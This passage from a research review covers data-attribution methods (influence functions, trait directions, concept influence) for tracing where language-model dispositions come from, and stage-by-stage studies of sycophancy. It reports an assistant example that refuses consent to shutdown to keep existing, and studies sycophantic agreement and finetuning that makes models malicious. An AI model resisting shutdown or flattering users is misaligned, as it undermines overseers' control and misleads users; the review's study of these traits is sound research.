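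K-FAC, which stays closer to the true curvature, assumes that the layers of the network don't interact and that, within a layer, the incoming signals are statistically unrelated to the gradients at its output. Under these assumptions, the table for a layer splits into two much smaller ones. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full table would have about 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have 16.8 million each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each, which requires another pass over the data. It still ignores interactions between layers. The extra pass seems to add little, since the rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the same sentences with both methods.

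Grosse and colleagues also used only the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. This omission might matter for studying trust in sources, because attention connects a claim to the name attached to it.

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly nudge the finished model's parameters, keeping them near their trained values, and record the penalties on the document and the query after each nudge. If the two penalties rise and fall together, the document supports the answer. For the four numbers above, this gives the same estimate of 0.25. In retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues found the method about as accurate as the best older method. However, there is no rigorous rule for how far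 to nudge the parameters, and that choice partly determines what the score means. In conference slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the method scales to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

All these methods can treat a finetuned assistant as if it had come straight from pretraining. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trace a finetuned model's answers back to its pretraining data with two inverse Hessians, one for each stage. They assume that finetuning moves the parameters only a short distance, and in the two pairs of models they checked, that distance was at most 8% of the parameters' overall size. They applied the method to a model with 3 billion parameters, which answered "China" when asked where fortune cookies originated. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence on that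 answer says that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. An influential document can evidently share a topic with an answer but contradict it, so a page debunking a conspiracy theory could rank high for a model that repeats the theory.

### What the first large studies found

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion. In their best-known example, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages included one about bishops in colonial America and another about coalition politics in Israel.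 These shared words such as "existing" with the answer but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer faces parting from its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

Influence also became more abstract in other ways as models grew. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that most influenced the original also influenced the translations, and much more strongly in larger models. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical answer, but that any one passage contributes far less than the information in a typical sentence, which means the models were not reciting their training data.

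Grosse and colleagues found that when a model played a role, the most influential texts mostly showed or described similar behaviour, which they take as evidence of imitation. By analogy, the distrustful model's doubts would come from texts about doubters. They also found that a text had significant influence only if phrases like those in the prompt came before phrases like those in the answer. If this holds for attitudes, an article that quotes an official statement and then questions it would contribute far more to the model's distrust than one that opens with the doubts and ends with the statement. But they searched only a fraction of the corpus, and they inferred imitation from reading the top passages, without removing the role-playing texts and pretraining again.

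Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and removed the limit on the search, scoring all 365 million passages in the corpus for each of about 5,400 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was much better at finding text that stated the fact, scoring 0.687 to TrackStar's 0.338. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so 1 means that such a passage always comes first.

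TrackStar did better than BM25 at finding passages that affected the model's answers. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from TrackStar raised it by 2.11% on average, and those from BM25 by 0.83%. The comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because the effect of one extra step on a finished model is close to what an influence function estimates. It still shows that a passage stating a fact can have little effect on the model's answer, and less than a passage that doesn't state it.

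The passages suggest why. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different person with the same first name, which may have helped the model guess Addis Ababa. For a poet's native language, the top result said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was formed. Very common facts also had fewer relevant passages among their top results than moderately common ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns very common facts early, so their gradients have shrunk by the end of training. A habit of doubt acquired early could be hard to trace for the same reason.

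### Facts and procedures

A disposition may be less like a fact than like a method that a model applies to many cases. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) compared the two by using EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on a model's answers to factual and simple mathematical questions. It tested Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with 40 questions of each kind per model. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the answers or their intermediate steps were in the 5 million documents.

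The models' answers to mathematical questions drew on documents that showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding the slope of a line appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording had produced the pattern by repeating the analysis with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

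This is the most encouraging result for tracing a disposition, because it means that influence scores can reveal something general that a model learned from many documents. But the 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so rare documents that mattered could be missing. Ruis and colleagues also tested whether removing influential documents lowered a model's accuracy, but they removed them from finetuning data, not from the pretraining corpus.

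### Influence compared with plain similarity

Influence functions take a lot of compute, so they should find documents that a keyword search can't. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) compares two rankings of the same 100,000 training documents, one by BM25, a keyword-search method, and one by EK-FAC, an influence estimate. It uses 100 prompts on everyday topics and six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1%, so the methods agree far more than chance would predict, but most of the documents on each list are missing from the other.

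Of the 100 documents most similar to the query, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. The overlap was 1% when influence was estimated with gradient similarity and 11% with EK-FAC, which is a better estimate, so much of the disagreement between simple influence scores and keyword search is probably error in the influence scores.

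Each prompt took about an hour on 16 processors, so Anders and colleagues suggest using keyword search to find candidate documents and influence to rank them. This shortcut is risky for dispositions. Threads about vaccines and bank failures may have influenced the distrustful model's answer about a ministry, but they share few words with the query, so a keyword search would discard them before anyone calculated their influence.

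Showing that a ranking is correct requires retraining, because two rankings can agree and both be wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) describes one such check, which tests how well attribution scores predict the effect of a change in the data. The check uses 256 subsets of the pretraining data at each of four model sizes, from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Predictions from RDS, an existing scoring method, had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the actual results at every size.

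### A controlled test

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a more direct test of whether influence functions find the right documents, using cases where the experimenter already knows which ones they are. The experimenter first picks a property and separates the sentences in the corpus that carry it from the rest. The experimenter then trains one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences, to confirm that the property was learned from them. Finally, the experimenter calculates influence in the full model and counts how many of the top sentences are among those withheld from the second model.

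Sindlinger and colleagues used small models of the GPT-2 type, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and two sorts of property. One was grammatical. They chose four patterns that depend on a few particular words or on rare kinds of sentence:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore")
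- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself")

A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The other kind of property was a fact linking two names, such as Paris and France. To pass, a model had to rank the right answer above all other candidates in three different wordings. For each fact, every sentence containing both names was removed, as were sentences containing only one of them, unless that name was too common.

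They ranked sentences by "influence contrast", a sentence's influence on the correct version of an item minus its influence on the incorrect version. Subtracting cancels the effect of whatever the two versions share, such as their topic. They drew the candidates from a sample of about 5 million sentences and used only items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The table gives results for the largest models. Its last column shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that carried the property, for the best of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC).

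| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Best share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

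Guessing would score 50% on the grammar items and close to zero on the facts. Influence functions clearly detect a signal, since few of the sentences they searched had the property. But the success rate varies widely and is highest for the pattern whose removal changed accuracy least. The filter for "there" probably missed some sentences, and the model could learn the pattern from what was left. K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

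Keyword search scored 100% at finding reflexive pronouns, since it matches the words themselves, while influence scored 30%. The low score is weaker evidence against influence than it looks, because many of the sentences that influence ranked highly contained related constructions, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which may also teach a model that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". The share of actual reflexives in the top ten was higher for models trained on less text. Sindlinger and colleagues see this as the same trend that Grosse and colleagues found, in which larger models draw on more loosely related text.

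For facts, the most influential sentences often didn't state the fact. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities (Paris, say, but not France), and only 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named a correct entity, and they probably ranked high because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

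Some of those single-name sentences may deserve a high influence ranking. A sentence about Paris makes "Paris" a more likely answer in general, and Chang and colleagues found the same effect for their passages. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many single-name sentences when they removed a fact from the corpus, yet they counted such a sentence as a miss when it ranked highly. The figures of 35% and 26% therefore reflect a strict measure of success. The test also used only small models and one seed.

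### Why a habit of doubt is harder

This test requires that a filter can separate text with the property from other text, and that particular documents contain the property. A habit of doubt probably meets neither condition.

A classifier used to filter out conspiratorial writing would catch the exposés and some debunkings that quote them. It would miss a sober court report showing that a ministry lied, though training on that report may instill doubt just as well. As the result for "there" shows, when a filter is incomplete, the model relearns most of the property from the remaining documents, so removing the others appears to have had little effect.

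It is also unclear whether the habit comes from any particular document. Suppose a model learned to doubt officials because, across thousands of news stories, denials often come shortly before admissions. Each story would contain only a denial or an admission, and none would look distrustful. A list of the ten most influential documents would therefore tell us little about such a habit, even if every score were exact.

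The scores are not exact, and for this habit researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. With reflexive pronouns, a researcher can count how many of the top sentences contain one. With the distrustful model, angry threads about ministries may rank highly only because of their subject. If the list looks irrelevant, the method may have failed, or it may have found the real but scattered evidence. Researchers can't predict how often a list for a diffuse trait would be right from the 86% for one grammatical pattern or the 35% for facts.

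Two features of these studies could still make such a list more informative. The first is the influence contrast, which would remove much of the effect of topic if the researcher wrote pairs of answers to the same official statement, alike in length and wording except that one expresses doubt and the other acceptance. The contrast was essential for "anymore" and the reflexive pronouns, where ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. The second is the test by Ruis and colleagues, which could then separate a habit from a collection of stories. A researcher would calculate the contrast for many invented statements about ministries, railways and banks, and check whether the same documents favour doubt in all of them. If they do, the pattern resembles the one for slope formulas, and if each subject has its own list, it resembles the one for facts. Either result would be a reason to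 choose certain documents for an ablation, but the ablation would still be needed.

In the formula, f can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the log-probability of an answer, the difference in log-probability between two answers, or a measure of the trait inside the model.

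## Scoring documents against a trait instead of a single answer

An influence function computed for the distrustful model's answer "That leaves a lot unexplained" can rank a document highly just because the document is about ministries. To trace the habit of doubt, a researcher needs a target that stays the same when the wording and subject change.

### Why a single answer is a poor target

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on data that included malicious answers and asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers then took the training text that most influenced this answer and grouped it by theme. The top themes included legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched incidental details of the answer and had little to do with its malice.

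Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK, a widely used influence approximation, ranked it first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of them made TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. Tracing a habit of doubt probably involves both difficulties, since many documents could teach it and many others resemble any given answer.

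Part of the problem is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, while the evidence for a fact is in only a few. The usual training penalty also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the penalty is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth as large. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with simple gradient similarity, these changes raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. This method suits facts, where the evidence may be a single name, but ten tokens may not capture doubt, which can run through a whole paragraph.

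Toxic language is closer to a disposition than a fact is. Matlin and colleagues report that Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and to odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and, during pretraining, penalised only the 2% of tokens where high scores clustered. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. This is strong evidence that influence scores can locate the source of a general trait, because the experiment changed pretraining itself. The method may not work as well for doubt, which is mostly expressed in ordinary words, whereas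 toxicity has a distinctive vocabulary.

### Finding a trait direction

Another solution is to define the trait using the model's activations, the list of several thousand numbers with which each layer represents a token. A trait direction, or persona vector, is a list of the same length that describes how the activations shift when the text displays the trait.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extract such directions from base models. Since a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to play a role, they give it a description of a character called Alex and an unfinished sentence to continue. For the trait they call "evil", one description makes Alex intent on harm and its counterpart makes him kind. The sentence might begin "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Twenty such openings and five pairs of descriptions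 give 100 combinations. A second model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the failures. They then average the activations at one layer over the text that remains and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking doubt and the second tracking how much the text concerns government. If doubtful continuations averaged (3, 5) and trusting ones averaged (1, 5), v would be the difference, (2, 0). The second number cancels because both sets of continuations concern government equally. Any other difference between the two sets would remain, so if the doubtful continuations were also angrier, v would partly be a direction for anger.

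Researchers check a direction by steering with it. They add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, and measure whether the trait becomes stronger on new prompts. In Olmo 3, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used random and shuffled directions as controls. Steering changes the model's activations and not its training data, so it shows that moving along v can produce the trait, but not where v came from.

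The direction v may not be the only one for its trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited the same trait with dialogues or stories instead of descriptions, they got noticeably different directions. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet each direction could steer the model on all three kinds of prompt.

One name can also cover several traits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise separately. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the model's text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the activations separated the modes perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. A researcher with a direction for "distrust" would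 need to check whether it tracks doubt about officials' claims or dislike of officials.

### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues put the trait direction into the influence formula. Where f was the log-probability of an answer, it becomes the strength of the trait in the model's activations:

f(θ) = v · a(q, θ)

Here a(q, θ) is the activations at the chosen layer for a query q, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The rest of the formula stays the same. A document now has positive influence if giving it more weight would push the activations for q further along v. The choice of query still matters, so they used the finetuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly. Using the top five answers gave similar results to using only the top one.

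They compared this with ordinary influence functions and with two shortcuts that need no Hessian. The times are for scoring 1,000 examples and leave out the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian, which the first two methods require.

| Method | What the score measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the probability of the query's answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the query's activations along v | 1,170 |
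| Projection difference | Activations of the training answer along v, minus those of the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations of the training answer along v | 57 |

Kowal and colleagues derive the shortcuts from Concept Influence by ignoring the curvature and how a parameter change carries over from one text to another. The vector filter is therefore a form of retrieval that matches attitude instead of words. It measures how strongly an example displays the trait, but doesn't estimate how training on that example would change the model.

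To test the methods, they finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems. Training on such narrow material can make a model malicious or sycophantic on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, finetuned again and had another model score the resulting model for the trait.

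Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions in every dataset, for both evil and sycophancy. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on all of them. Qwen's evil score was near 1% after training on the full insecure code dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected subset. These results come from an intervention, since the researchers changed the finetuning data and retrained.

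The shortcuts worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour being tested. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical data. But on the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made the model malicious. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, even if training on it makes the model malicious. A vector filter would probably miss the sober court report about a lying ministry for the same reason, while a method that estimates the effect of training might find it.

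The opinions dataset comes closest to conspiratorial framing. In one bad answer, leaked documents reveal a secret German plan to dominate Europe. For the question about revenge, Concept Influence picked out themes such as conspiracy theories, historical oppression and criminality, while ordinary influence picked out tax relief. But Kowal and colleagues scored the finetuned models only for evil and sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became more conspiratorial or credulous.

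On real data the advantage was less clear. Kowal and colleagues finetuned a base model on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. The model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best here, and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions only when more than 10% of the data remained.

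Half of each synthetic dataset was bad, so harmful examples were easy to find. In a pretraining corpus, the relevant text may be rare or spread thinly, and computing time becomes a serious obstacle. At the speeds in the table, scoring the 3.9 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix would take about 7 years with the vector filter and 145 years with Concept Influence, unless the work were split across many machines.

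Documents can also be scored against a rule that combines many features. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used 75 internal features to predict when a 3-billion-parameter model would refuse a request, then estimated how each of 200 finetuning examples would change that prediction rule. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the rule predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome. The features could also be hard to label. One responded both to requests for conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and to requests for the subject line of a business email, so scoring documents against it as a "conspiracy" feature would also have selected some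 business correspondence.

### Directions that appear early in pretraining

If a trait direction exists before post-training begins, post-training can't have created it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. In Apertus, another open model, they were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The directions could have formed earlier in both models, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text that displays the trait.

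The traits emerged at different points in pretraining. In Olmo 3, steering towards evil reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished assistants, although later ones generally had a stronger effect. The main exception was evil in Apertus, where directions from the first 13 trillion of about 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model. In Olmo 3, preference training reduced the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy more than any other stage.

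This is good evidence that post-training inherits representations of these traits from pretraining, but much weaker evidence about the disposition itself. A direction for evil means that the model can represent malicious text, as any good predictor of novels and forum threads must. The disposition depends on where the model's activations fall along that direction without steering, and the base model's average unsteered evil score was only 1.5 out of 100. Similarly, finding a direction for distrust in an early checkpoint would not show whether the model doubts official statements by default.

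A direction's early appearance also doesn't show which documents produced it. If the corpus is well mixed, the first 13 billion tokens contain the same kinds of text as the next 13 billion, and the model might have learned the same direction from either. The directions also kept changing during pretraining. In Olmo 3, the earliest direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, so later text did much to shape the final direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open which aspects of the data form these directions.

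They nevertheless suggest intervening in pretraining, especially its earliest stages. An experiment on another internal target gives a reason for doubt. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. They calculated which training sequences most influenced the formation of these heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then repeated that part of pretraining. Removing the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with random sequences made little difference.

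This test intervened directly on pretraining data, so it shows that the selected sequences mattered. But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them, and grew considerably stronger even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the sequences. If a habit of doubt forms the same way, removing the highest-scoring documents would only postpone it. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because continuing patterns helps a model predict nearly all text, while doubting officials helps with far less.

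### Scoring whole regions of a corpus

When thousands of documents each contribute a little to a trait, errors in their individual scores can hide the pattern. Averaging over groups reduces those errors. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for Olmo 3's training data, using tests of ability instead of a disposition. They sorted web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, such as social life in question-and-answer forums. They then sampled about 10,000 documents from each bin and scored all 5.68 million with TrackStar. The influence of a bin on a test is the average score over all its documents and all the test's questions:

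influence of bin k on test T = average of s(z, q) over documents z in k and questions q in T

A bin can also score below zero, which means its text tends to push the model away from the answers. The researchers express each score in standard deviations from the average bin, so scores within a test are comparable.

The pattern of influence for SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the patterns for tests of scientific reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The bin that most supported SocialIQA combined literature with customer support. It scored +16.0 on that test and between −1.9 and −7.3 on the others. Its documents are short and full of "I" and "you". But the signs are not entirely stable. In a version of the analysis that accounted for which questions the model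 got right, the bin's score for scientific reasoning changed from −1.9 to +6.0.

This map is correlational, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues say in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), an earlier version of the work. They tested it with unlearning, further training that pushes a model to forget chosen text. In 72 pairs, they compared unlearning text from high-influence bins with unlearning random text on the same topic. Unlearning the high-influence text lowered SocialIQA accuracy by 1.60 percentage points more. The difference was about 0.2 points for the two knowledge tests and −0.26 points for scientific reasoning, where unlearning the random text lowered accuracy more.

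The intervention therefore gives clear but modest support on one test out of four. It also acts on a finished base model, which isn't the same as pretraining without the text. Matlin and colleagues warn elsewhere that a model can recover forgotten behaviour after training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. The project used about 37,000 processor-hours, nearly as many as two of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, so for some questions a direct ablation would take no more compute.

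Bins of this kind are also poorly suited to tracing attitudes. A bin of political news contains some articles that express trust in officials and others that express distrust, and their opposite effects on the model's tendency to doubt could cancel out in the average. A researcher could split each bin before averaging, either by stance or by the model's activations on each document along a direction for distrust.

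Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing any behaviour as the target. They measure how far each example moves the model towards the parameters it has at the end of pretraining, θ*:

contribution = (distance to θ* before the update)² − (distance to θ* after the update)²

If a parameter is at 4 and its final value is 10, an update that moves it to 5 reduces the squared distance to that final value from 36 to 25, so the update's contribution is 11. An update that moves the parameter away from its final value has a negative contribution.

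Nishida and colleagues estimated this from the checkpoints of 18 Pythia runs, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Literature tended to contribute more early in training, and science and technology more later. The pattern was clearest among the lowest-scoring examples in models of at least 410 million parameters. The highest-scoring examples showed no single trend across all six model sizes. The shift did not appear consistently when they instead measured influence on predicting text from particular subjects.

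The score also depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. For one model, replacing the final checkpoint at step 143,000 with the one at step 30,000 gave rankings that correlated at −0.55 with the originals. All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the data and retrain. They also measured changes in the model's parameters, not its behaviour, so an example could contribute a lot to those changes without making the model any more or less distrustful. The estimate from checkpoints is least accurate early in training, when Olmo 3's first trait directions appeared. It correlated with the exact contribution at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and at 0.95 after step 100,000.

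## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

Researchers can also measure behaviour directly by giving every saved checkpoint of a model the same test and seeing when the score changes. This method is most useful when developers also publish the data and recipe for each training stage. Several groups applied it to sycophancy in 2026.

Knowing when a trait appears in training narrows down its possible causes. If sycophancy first appears after preference training, for example, that stage's data and the way the model learns from them become more likely causes. But, as with trait directions, this doesn't identify the documents responsible, and a later stage may only bring out something the model learned earlier. Developers also usually release one run per training recipe, so a change between checkpoints may partly reflect the random seed.

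### How preference training could cause sycophancy

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant may learn to agree.

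Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer y is proportional to:

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(β × reward for y)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If agreement gets a reward of 1, correction gets 0 and the strength of the training, β, is 1, the weight on agreement grows from 0.2 to 0.54 while the weight on correction stays at 0.8. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time. With the rewards reversed, it agrees 8% of the time. Under the original rewards, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time rises only to about 3%, because this kind of training reweights answers that the model already gives.

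Whether sycophancy rises or falls therefore depends on whether agreeing answers get higher rewards than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. A model that had gone through preference training was also more sycophantic than its finetuned counterpart.

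This is good evidence for the mechanism. But the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so under the theory, preference training could lower a model's average sycophancy as well as raise it.

### Three benchmarks at successive checkpoints

In November 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared the stages directly in three open families: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. It used three benchmarks:

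- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then disputes the answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The score is the share of cases in which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The Perez benchmark describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in philosophy, politics or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.
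- ELEPHANT measures what Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, call social sycophancy, an excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. A second model judges whether advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Supervised finetuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
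| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

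Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised finetuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. On this evidence, most of the sycophancy is in place before preference training begins.

The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages, because a neutral model would score 50% on the Perez benchmark rather than 0%. Olmo 3's finetuned checkpoint reaches 85% of the final model's score on that benchmark, but only 68% of the final model's margin above 50%. More than half of Olmo 3's rise on the benchmark, 11.7 of 21.9 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

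A missing checkpoint can also hide the effect of a training stage. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during midtraining, then more than doubled to 53.4% during finetuning. Without the checkpoint between those stages, finetuning would seem to have lowered the score.

The large rise on ELEPHANT during finetuning is only partly relevant to beliefs. Emotional validation and indirectness jumped in all three model families, but both may be part of an assistant's conversational style. The base models already commonly accepted doubtful premises, which is closer to credulity.

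To find which training data might be responsible, the researchers extracted a sycophancy direction from each final model and measured how strongly examples from each stage activated it. Finetuning and preference data scored about equally in SmolLM3, preference data scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3, and finetuning data scored higher in Tülu 3. But finetuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were finetuning datasets. The researchers conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from finetuning data.

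That conclusion is weaker than the checkpoint results. The highest-scoring datasets contained many personas, named individuals and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Steering Olmo 3 along its sycophancy direction raised its sycophancy score by less than one point out of 100, compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3. In preference training, a model also learns from the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and the preferred answers scored higher on average in all three families. Other models wrote much of the finetuning data, and if their own preference training made them sycophantic, preference training would be an indirect cause.

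### A preference dataset without sycophantic examples

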